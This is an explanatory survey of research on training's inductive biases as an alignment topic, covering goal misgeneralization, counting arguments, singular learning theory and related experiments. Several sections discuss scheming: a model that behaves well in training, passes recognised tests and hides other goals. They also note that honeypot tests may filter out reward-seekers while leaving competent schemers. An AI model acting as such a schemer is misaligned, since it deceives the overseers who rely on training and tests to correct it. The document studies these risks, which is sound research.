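# Theory of Training's Inductive Biases as a Direction for AI Alignment Research

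## What is an inductive bias, and why might alignment need a theory of it?

An inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Every machine learning method has one, because a finite set of examples never determines what a system should do with other inputs. Researchers have mostly studied inductive biases to explain why neural networks predict as well as they do. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems try to do what people want, study them because they suspect that these biases determine whether a system that behaves well in training will continue to behave well afterwards. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, listed the theory of these biases in its 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals.

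### Training and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. The loss measures the network's error on the training data, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error on small batches of data. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives rewards, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to high reward.

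Many parameter settings usually reach about the same low loss. Some of them compute the same function, while others compute functions that agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine a single solution. The data therefore leave open how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training inputs, which is called its out-of-distribution generalisation. Since each training run ends with one particular network, something else in the training process determines that behaviour.

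Bayesian statistics offers an idealised version of the situation. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian learner gives each parameter setting w a prior probability φ(w). After n examples with average loss ℓ(w), it arrives at the Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n · ℓ(w)).

As a Bayesian learner sees more training examples, parameter settings with high loss quickly lose probability, while settings with equal loss keep the ratio the prior gave them, so the learner's inductive bias is explicit in its prior. SGD has no explicit statement of its bias, since it computes no posterior and the parameters it finds need not be the ones a posterior would favour.

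The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so running to the end earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent was still skilled at the game but had learned a goal nobody intended. It made its way to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

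This can be hard to see from a score alone. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later run on the same game in which a standard agent, trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Without the baseline, the 59.13% might be mistaken for the score of an agent that seeks the coin but is mediocre at it.

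The failure was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that it became less likely as the training levels became more varied. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. This result also reflects inductive bias, because training produced that broad rule even though "run to the last fifth, then look for the coin" would have earned the same reward. The bias therefore led to an unwanted goal with one dataset and the wanted goal with a slightly different one, and the experimenters had no theory to predict where the line between the two would fall.

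### The argument from data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how this happens. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Alignment methods mostly work by shaping the training data.
2. Training data shape a model's internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations that form inside it.
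3. Internal structure determines how the model behaves in new situations.
4. Tests on known inputs cannot separate models that agree on those inputs and differ elsewhere.

If all of this holds, developers program their systems indirectly, through data that shapes the systems' internal structure, and they cannot confirm the result by watching behaviour.

In practice, alignment methods change the data that a language model in effect learns from. Developers train the model further on examples of good conduct or on people's judgements of which answer is better. As evidence that data shapes a model's internal structure, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to small language models, which learn pairs of adjacent words first, then longer sequences, then more intricate patterns such as matching nested brackets. It is hard to deny that structure shapes behaviour, since a network's outputs result from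 its internal computation, but the field lacks a mathematical account of the connection.

The argument depends most on the claim about testing. If developers could test every situation that matters, they could discard bad models without knowing why training had produced them. The claim is trivially true in one sense, because for any finite set of tests, some possible network passes them all and fails elsewhere. But this supports the conclusion only if training has a real chance of producing such a network and developers can't devise the test that would expose it. CoinRun meets only the first condition. Somebody thought of moving the coin, which revealed the flaw at once, and adding a little variety to the training levels removed it. With a general-purpose system, it is much harder to know what to test.

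Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the problem can also arise when solutions do not tie on training loss. Suppose the intended behaviour alone has the lowest loss. Human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, so a heuristic that complies on most training inputs may be far simpler. Under singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, learning can favour the simpler solution despite its slightly higher loss while data are limited. Specifying the goal more carefully would then not be enough.

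Even so, the premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because someone who could reliably read the structure of a finished model would not need to know how the data had produced it. The paper proposes work on both reading structure and shaping it through the choice of data. Its critics doubt that either requires theory, or that theory can achieve it.

### The counting argument

Testing helps least against scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to keep or gain the power to pursue other goals later. Much of the literature calls this deceptive alignment. A scheming model has a motive to pass any test it recognises as a test, so in training it looks just like a model with the aims its developers intended. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argued that if developers cannot distinguish the two models by their behaviour, then which one training produces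 depends on training's inductive biases.

His answer begins with a counting argument, illustrated by a god who wants people to follow the Bible. One person follows it because he shares the god's values exactly. Another wants to find out what the book asks and do it. A third cares about something else and follows the book to stay out of hell. There is essentially one way to be the first person and there are several ways to be the second, but the third can care about anything. If scheming models resemble the third person, possible schemers vastly outnumber the other possible models. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states the argument in general terms. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect Xs unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys.

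Hubinger also makes the point in terms of complexity. In his argument, a model consists of a picture of the world, a planning procedure, and a goal. Any capable model needs much the same picture and procedure, so differences in complexity come from the goal. A model with the intended goal has to specify that goal in full, however complicated it is. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal, because it can use its picture of the world to work out what training rewards. As developers ask for more complicated things, the intended goal takes longer to specify, while the schemer's goal can stay as simple as before.

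The counting argument assumes that similar training runs converge on much the same solution whatever route they take. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view, but he also made a separate argument in case the route does matter. He supposes that early in training a model picks up rough proxies for the rewarded goal, such as heading right in CoinRun, while also learning about the world, including the fact that it is in training. SGD could then improve performance slowly, by correcting the proxies one at a time, or it could turn a proxy into a long-term goal. A model with a long-term goal of getting gold coins has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so its performance jumps. Hubinger expects SGD to take this second path because it is shorter.

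Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, sets out the counting argument more carefully and gives it less credence. To do well on a task that rewards gold coins, a non-scheming model has to value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as behaving well in training helps it get them. The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, concludes that SGD probably selects a schemer because many more goals would produce one. He does not accept this inference, because it treats every individual model as equally likely when training may favour a whole class. Similarly, if a man prefers Mexican food, it matters little that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one.

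Selection during training can also outweigh a large difference in numbers. Suppose schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2^100 to one, a figure Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step of SGD at least halves the set of candidate models. Then selection in favor of non-schemers only has to equal a hundred extra steps to overcome the odds, and a very large training run may contain more than a million. Carlsmith keeps a "hazy" version of the argument, which is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a good reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is unprincipled. Based on this and other considerations, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human and trained with baseline methods.

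### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) answer the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but fails on new ones. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because generalising requires a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. By the counting argument's logic, training should therefore nearly always produce overfitting.

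They work this out for the addition of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are roughly 10^430,100,828 possible functions. A training set of 992 problems rules out most of them but leaves about 10^430,096,561 that fit it perfectly, nearly all of which get the unseen sums wrong. Real networks still learn to add, even though networks can also represent bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on held-out data, and found them close, in parameter space, to the good networks that SGD reaches on its own.

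Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to every outcome when one knows no reason to favour any. The rule's answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. They extend the criticism to Carlsmith's hazy version, and they doubt that trained networks contain a separate slot that could hold one goal or another. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

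Hubinger and others replied in the discussion beneath the essay that a sound counting argument has to weight solutions by how readily training finds them. Belrose and Pope count functions, but training moves among parameter settings. The parameter-function map, which assigns each parameter setting the function the network computes with it, sends far more settings to some functions than to others. For example, if data points lie on a straight line, only one line fits them but infinitely many wild curves do, so counting functions favours the curves. However, a line needs little of the network's capacity, so most parameters can vary without changing the output, whereas a curve that memorises every point constrains them. Counting settings should therefore favour the line. On this account, a properly weighted count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

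The reply preserves the form of the argument but removes most of its force. One participant asked what the counting adds if simplicity supplies the weights. The argument would have to show that schemers still outweigh honest models after weighting, and nobody in the exchange had measured the weights. Hubinger had said in his talk that researchers do not understand inductive biases very well. The parody refutes the strict argument, but it does not show that the weights favour honest models. Success at unseen sums is evidence about inputs that resemble the training data, and a capable schemer would get those sums right too. Belrose and Pope need positive claims about inductive bias to reach a figure as low as 0.1%. One of their claims is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response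 to subtle cues.

In the same discussion, one participant observed that randomising the coin's position in a couple of percent of training episodes had fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, although astronomically many odd rules would also have fitted those episodes. The reply was that a CoinRun agent cannot scheme. For a model that can, giving the right answers during training is the best way to serve any long-term goal, so every such goal fits every training episode. If so, more varied data would not separate the goals, and the CoinRun fix would fail. The dispute seems to depend less on the principle of indifference than on whether training produces the ability to scheme before or after it settles the model's goals.

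### Short descriptions and fast computation

Weighting by simplicity depends on what counts as simple. Hubinger distinguishes the length of the description needed to specify an algorithm in the network's parameters from the computation the algorithm needs each time it runs. A preference for short descriptions is a simplicity bias, and a preference for little computation is a speed bias, or speed prior. According to a comment on *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, the term "speed prior" comes from a proposal made in 2000, before alignment was a field.

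Biases toward simplicity and speed may have opposite effects on scheming. A schemer can have a shorter description because its goal can be very short, but it needs more computation. It must reason from that goal to the conclusion that it should behave well, and it must keep checking whether it is time to stop. A model that has the intended goal doesn't need these steps. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a strong enough speed prior would eliminate the extra thinking that deception needs.

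Hubinger doubts that a bias towards speed would be practical for developers. He cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest model able to fit the training data exactly did worst on new data. He concludes that simplicity helps more than speed on real-world data, and that developers seeking better generalisation will move towards simplicity. *Deception? I ain't got time for that* describes the same problem, that simple functions tend to generalise well but simple programs may be more likely to deceive.

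Carlsmith estimated the size of both effects. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most a million parameters. A schemer that left honesty out of its goal would therefore save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. This overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway and saves only the parameters needed to point its motives at the concept. By another rough calculation, the saving is about 50 parameters. As for speed, if the model can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and deciding to play along takes ten, the schemer uses a thousandth of its computation on that decision. Carlsmith concludes that the schemer's disadvantage in speed is probably larger than its advantage in simplicity.

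Carlsmith rightly calls the calculation initial and hazy. It compares a fraction of parameters with a fraction of computing steps as though training penalized both equally, which nobody has shown. A model that could store the conclusion "behave well for now" would not have to derive it each time, and the machinery for scheming also takes up parameters. Parameter counts are also used in two different ways. Hubinger's evidence against the speed prior is about networks with few parameters, while Carlsmith counts the parameters an algorithm uses as a measure of its simplicity. The first is the size of the whole network and the second is the part of it that one algorithm uses, but it is still not obvious that the translation experiment bears on speed at all.

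### Selection by behaviour

Most of this debate sets the schemer against the model with the intended goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, widen the field. Their unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model that judges the work. Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motives would do best under that regime, and they find three kinds:

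- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over how the deployed system behaves, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to something else.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, that add up to the rewarded behaviour.

The motives developers intend are generally not on the list. If some of the tests contain mistakes, a model that passes even the mistaken tests gets more reward than one that writes the code its developers meant. Intended motives may still survive, because training does not fully optimise behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried some of the tricks that would have increased their reward.

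The counting argument therefore has a smaller role, as one of several "implicit priors", which are considerations other than rewarded behaviour that affect which motive training produces. It favours schemers over fitness-seekers. Simplicity favours both over kludges, since one general motive can cover every context. Speed favours fitness-seekers over schemers, and perhaps kludges over either. A schemer that only pursues reward during training may also lose its other aims through disuse.

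Developers can also test a model by offering it high reward for a harmful act. A reward-seeker should accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that wants to reach deployment should decline. Repeated tests may therefore remove reward-seekers and leave competent schemers.

Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model will be of little use if early accidents of training fix a system's motives. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model omits a larger factor, how an AI's own reflection changes what it wants, and that this might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also stresses that the best-adapted patterns of all three kinds behave alike in training but can act very differently in deployment. Which kind a developer gets then depends on the implicit priors, and Mallen and Shlegeris give the direction of each prior's effect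 but don't estimate its size.

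## What do the existing theories say training selects for?

Researchers have two main theories of how much weight to give each solution, which the counting argument left out. One comes from studying the parameter-function map, and the other is singular learning theory (SLT). Both describe an idealised learner that samples parameter settings from a probability distribution, so applying either to real training requires a reason to think that SGD behaves like that learner.

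### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked what a network computes when its parameters are drawn at random, before any training. The probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of parameter space that f occupies. They took an upper bound on it from algorithmic information theory:

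P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound comes from giving the most common functions the shortest codes. A function with probability P(f) then needs a code about log₂(1/P(f)) bits long, so one that fills a thousandth of the space needs about ten bits on top of a description of the network. A complex function has no such short description, so it can't fill much of the space.

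The bound is only an upper limit, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say it does not prove that any particular map is biased. They therefore sampled random parameter settings of a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion random settings would almost certainly never give the same function twice. Instead, the estimated probabilities spanned 39 orders of magnitude, and the fitted curve gives the most common function about 1% of the parameter space. All the high-probability functions were simple, as measured by how well a list of their outputs compresses. The same network generalised badly when the function it had to learn was complex, so the bias helps only if most real-world problems are simple.

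*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a related objection to all these explanations. Classical learning theory measures the simplicity of a class of models and proves that simple classes generalise, whereas the newer accounts measure the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. Valle Pérez and colleagues do derive a bound on error, but only by assuming that SGD samples almost uniformly from the parameters that fit the data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also questions whether it is useful to treat the networks' bias as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity, since that bias is one of many possible restrictive assumptions.

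It is also unclear which kind of simplicity training favours. In the seven-input network, a function's probability correlated with several measures of simplicity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's parameters small, as developers commonly do, amounts to a strong preference for short programs. It also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates parameter size to circuit size. The difference matters for scheming because a circuit needs parts for every step of a computation. A bias towards small circuits would therefore penalise a schemer's extra reasoning, while a bias towards short programs would not.

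### Does SGD behave like random sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption about SGD directly. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting points, stopped each copy once it classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, here the probability that a random network computes the function, given that the network fits the training data.

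The two agreed closely across several kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and data that included images and film reviews. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the small set of functions with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias. The optimiser and settings such as batch size had measurable but smaller effects.

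This is good evidence about ordinary generalisation but weaker evidence about alignment. All the tasks had only two possible answers. Mingard and colleagues also estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, which match randomly drawn networks exactly only when the networks are infinitely wide. According to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post on the field's record, the best-known account of how infinitely wide networks train leaves out feature learning, in which a network forms its own internal representations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to explain those representations.

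Another problem is how Mingard and colleagues defined a function. They identified each function by its labels on a fixed test set, so they would have counted a schemer and an honest model as the same function if both gave the same test answers.

### Singular learning theory

SLT starts from the same mismatch between parameters and functions but measures it locally. Take a parameter setting at a minimum of the loss, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within t of that minimum. As t shrinks towards zero,

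V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. If a model has d parameters and all of them matter, the near-optimal settings form a ball of radius about √t, whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2. Each parameter that can vary freely without changing the loss lowers the LLC by 1/2. A low LLC therefore means that few parameters are effectively used. Halving the permitted error also means that it takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters.

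The LLC affects learning through the posterior. The posterior weight of a region U around a minimum u is the total, over the region, of the prior times exp(−n·ℓ(w)). Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The settings that count have a volume of about n^(−λ), so the weight of the region is about exp(−n·ℓ(u)) · n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

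F(U) ≈ n·ℓ(u) + λ·log n.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Now compare a simple, less accurate solution with a complex, accurate one. Let Δℓ be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ the extra LLC of the complex one. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

log(odds for the simple solution) ≈ Δλ·log n − n·Δℓ.

The simple solution is more probable as long as n/log n is below Δλ/Δℓ. With an LLC gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, and ignoring lower-order terms, this holds until about 9,100 samples. At 9,000 samples the odds are still about three to one for the simple solution, but at 10,000 they are about 2,700 to one against it. Researchers call such an abrupt switch a phase transition.

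If the two losses are equal, the second term is zero and the odds are n^Δλ. When Δλ is 10, the odds at a thousand samples are 10^30 to one, and more data of the same kind increases them. This is the case closest to scheming, where both models do equally well in training.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one aligned. The formula does not refer to goals, and it would favour honest models if they had the lower LLC. The paper does not estimate the LLC of any honest or scheming model.

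The formula also describes a Bayesian learner. To apply it to training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that the solutions SGD favors after some number of steps resemble those the posterior favors after some number of samples, and that both numbers grow together. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, provide some support by modeling the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. Under reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a steady state that is a version of the posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. The version of the abstract for a 2026 conference qualifies this steady state with "if it exists". Because of the adjustment for accessibility, Hubinger's worry that the route taken in training matters could still apply. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic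 potentials* (2026) notes another difference, which is that SGD usually trains on one fixed dataset, whose loss may have a different geometry from the expected loss that SLT analyses.

### A low LLC need not mean a simple function

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that SLT does not explain why networks generalise. Skalse, who also worked on the Mingard study, thinks SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling. He objects that inductive bias depends on the prior and the parameter-function map, and SLT abstracts away from both.

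Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to x⁴. According to a reply by Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, the coefficients are θ1, θ2θ3, θ4θ5θ6 and so on, up to a product of five parameters for x⁴. The only training example pairs the input 1 with the output 1, so both the constant 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest LLC, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the model will be biased toward a complex function over a simple one.

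The example does not work as stated, because the two solutions have equal LLCs. If the inputs vary and the data come from whichever solution is under study, the loss is lowest only when all five coefficients are right, and near that point it behaves like a sum of five squared errors. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to the LLC whether its parameters have to multiply to one or to zero, so both solutions have an LLC of 5/2. They differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, and this gives the constant a small advantage. If the single training example is all the data there will ever be, both LLCs are 1/2. Skalse changed the example after a reader told him that he had the parameters the wrong way round. Reversing the order of the coefficients gives x⁴ the small advantage instead, but the LLCs stay equal.

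A better example supports his general point. The model f(x) = (1 + θ³)x⁴ has one parameter, θ, and the data again come from the solution under study. The LLC is 1/6 at θ = 0, where the function is x⁴, and 1/2 at θ = −1, where the function is zero everywhere.

Murfet accepted that such models exist. He replied that Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function regardless of how it is represented, while the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within one particular model. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He distinguished this from the question of why neural networks in particular do generalise on real data, and conceded that SLT has not answered that question and that some expository writing had led people to think it had. He still sees progress in Watanabe's result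 that expected error is roughly the loss plus (λ + ν)/n, where ν is another quantity from the theory. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low λ and ν. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial, and said that Murfet had stated the criticism better than he had himself.

The two also agreed on more than the essay's title suggests. Skalse called his polynomial "definitely pathological" and expects low LLCs to go with simplicity in real networks. Another participant explained why they might. If a three-neuron network generated the data, a four-neuron network can fit them with one neuron to spare, and that neuron's parameters can vary freely, which lowers the LLC. Fitting data from a four-neuron network would take all four neurons. Skalse replied that this argument assumes small networks describe the world well.

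Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. As one reader pointed out, the bound on P(f) holds for any simple parameter-function map, including the one used in polynomial fitting, which can generalise badly. The bound explains why complex functions get little parameter space in all such models, but not why neural networks give so much of it to the simple functions that turn out to be useful. Alignment researchers therefore cannot yet use either theory to calculate, from descriptions of two candidate models, which one training will favour.

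### How much data the limit needs

The free energy formula becomes exact as the amount of data grows while the model stays the same size. Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, objects that real networks may never get near that limit. They have many parameters, and in the worst case the formula's guarantee needs a number of samples exponential in some power of the parameter count. Vaintrob has worked on the LLC himself and praises many of the experiments.

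The theory also needs parameters to be exactly redundant. For example, if the loss is w₁² + εw₂², with ε tiny but not zero, the LLC is 1, the same as for any ordinary two-parameter model. But until the sample size n reaches about 1/ε, the second parameter hardly matters and the model behaves as though its LLC were 1/2. An estimate made at realistic sample sizes could therefore be informative about learning without being the quantity in Watanabe's theorem. Vaintrob, who holds a similar view, would call the experiments thermodynamics of learning and does not think they confirm SLT proper.

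Vaintrob's main example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Physicists' mean field theory, which replaces the interactions among many neurons with an average, gives predictions for this task that he says experiments have confirmed. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the network's answers are correct because the neurons' errors average out. The free energy then depends on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, and no single minimum controls it. Its leading coefficient can be irrational, whereas SLT requires a rational one. The mean field description holds until the number of samples is exponential in the number of neurons.

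Vaintrob also considers approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones, a common way to fine-tune language models with fewer resources. SLT gives a clear answer if some directions in the matrix matter and the others contribute exactly nothing. In trained networks, the contributions tend to shrink gradually from one direction to the next, and he finds that SLT then fails to predict even roughly how free energy grows with data. He admits that his model of fine-tuning is simplified, and that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic in practice.

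Murfet had already addressed the general worry in his exchange with Skalse. He said that whether the formula holds at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and that it had worked surprisingly well with little data in small models, though its use for large language models remained open. A defender of SLT made a similar argument in the discussion beneath *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, pointing out that physicists routinely rely on similar approximations. A critic there guessed that large networks start to generalise well before the terms SLT keeps outweigh the terms it drops. The critic added that theorists could check this by working out particular cases, and that experiments might not be measuring the true LLC. Neither Murfet nor the defender addressed the modular addition result. That result concerns Bayesian learning itself, so a proof that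 SGD resembles Bayesian sampling would not answer it either.

### Reinforcement learning and post-training

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers. But much of the training that shapes an AI system's motives happens in post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a network that has already learned from a large body of text. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the system's own actions determine what data it sees next.

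In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) partly extend SLT to reinforcement learning. They replace loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could earn. They treat each complete episode as one sample, and they reweight episodes from earlier versions of the agent so that these can count as evidence about the current policy. The free energy formula then keeps its form. A simple policy with higher regret can have lower free energy than a complex one with lower regret until n/log n reaches the LLC gap divided by the regret gap. Elliott and colleagues found the predicted stages when they trained an agent in a small grid world.

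The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy would expect from the same starting point. This holds in deterministic environments if the model can represent an optimal policy, but it often fails in environments with randomness. For policies that are not optimal, the formula also needs a further condition that researchers have to check case by case. That condition matters here because the simple, misaligned policy in the argument has higher regret than the intended one, and so is not optimal. How the result relates to SGD is still an open question, as it is in supervised learning.

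Elliott and colleagues apply the idea to language models by analogy. A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, may learn a simple rule such as "longer is better". The original formula covers this step because it is supervised learning. Training a language model against that reward model adds a second bias, and no theorem describes how the two combine. Elliott and colleagues also suggest that training might favour gathering resources because this could be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each environment. They have not calculated an LLC for either.

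Both theories are harder to apply when training starts from an already trained network. The parameter-function account weighs functions by how often random parameters produce them, but post-training does not start from random parameters. In SLT, the prior affects only terms that stop mattering as data accumulate. A short post-training run may provide too little data for those terms to stop mattering, and its result would then depend mostly on the network that earlier training produced.

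## What have experiments shown?

According to the free energy formula, a network should pass through simple, less accurate solutions before it reaches complex, accurate ones. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2.65-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence contained 16 noisy points from a linear relationship, and the network had to predict each point's value from the points before it. The relationship's coefficients, called the task, came from a fixed set of M tasks.

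Two methods do well here. Ridge regression, a standard statistical technique, estimates the coefficients from the points seen so far and works for any task. The other method memorises the M training tasks and finds which of them best match the points, which is more accurate on those tasks but less accurate on new ones. With up to 128 tasks, the trained networks behaved like the memorising method, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first became more like ridge regression during training and then less like it, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose.

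Other researchers had already seen this detour, so seeing it again did not test the theory. But nobody had checked whether the memorising solution's local learning coefficient (LLC) grows with M and overtakes that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour appears, as the theory implies. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. The two estimates crossed roughly where the researchers expected.

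Other results fit the theory less well. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks stopped growing above 32 tasks, perhaps because they hadn't fully memorised the tasks. The formula implies that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between SGD and a Bayesian learner as possible reasons. The formula's leading terms also don't explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and later switches to a simpler, general solution.

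In this experiment, only the simple solution generalised, and further training replaced it. A bias towards simplicity can therefore favour the behaviour a developer wants, and stopping training early can preserve that behaviour.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

In a grid world studied by Elliott and colleagues, the early solution was the unwanted one. A mouse had to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Before the experiment, Elliott and colleagues used their version of the free energy formula to predict that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the prediction about the LLC was more informative.

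At first, the agent moved up or left at random, whatever it saw. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average LLC was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. If training stopped in the second phase, the agent would look much like the CoinRun agent.

Both predictions held, but the test was lenient. A policy that responds to the cheese in more situations is more complex by almost any measure, so other theories would also predict a rise. The predictions did not include the number of episodes before each switch. Elliott and colleagues also chose the settings for these 25 runs because they most often produced both transitions. When they gave distant rewards slightly more weight, the agent skipped the middle phase.

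### Working backwards from structure to data

If data determine a model's internal structure, a developer might be able to choose a structure and calculate the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, attempt this using susceptibilities. A susceptibility is how much a measured feature of a model's internal structure responds to a small change in the training data. Let φ be the feature, such as how much the loss varies when only one part of the network changes, and let h be the extra weight given to some kind of example. Then

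χ = (1/nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h,

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the Bayesian posterior near the trained parameters, and nβ sets how strongly the data count in that posterior.

Researchers can estimate this without retraining. They sample many parameter settings near the trained ones and check whether the settings with high φ also have unusually high loss on the example. If they do, giving the example more weight makes those settings less probable, so ⟨φ⟩ falls and the susceptibility is negative.

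Wang and Murfet collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each feature and a column for each example. A small change in the data, dh, then changes the features by

dμ = χ · dh.

To go the other way, they use the matrix's pseudoinverse, χ†, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces a target change in structure:

dh = χ† · dμ.

The calculation splits the matrix into pairs, each linking one pattern in the data to one pattern in the network with strength σ. If σ is 2, moving the network pattern by 6 units takes a change of 3 units along the matching data pattern. Weakly linked network patterns need large changes in the data, and changing the data cannot move those with no link.

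### Speeding up and blocking a circuit

The first main test used a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. Some heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the current token is "the", heads in the first layer help those in the second find the earlier "the" and copy the word that followed it.

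One of the strongest pairs in the susceptibility matrix linked repeated phrases to this circuit. Wang and Murfet therefore predicted that giving the tokens in these phrases more weight in the loss would make the circuit form sooner, and that giving them less would delay or prevent it. They trained four models at each of four weightings: zero, normal, double and quadruple. At zero weight, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. At the higher weights, it formed earlier and became stronger, and the models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while those with normal weight had one or two.

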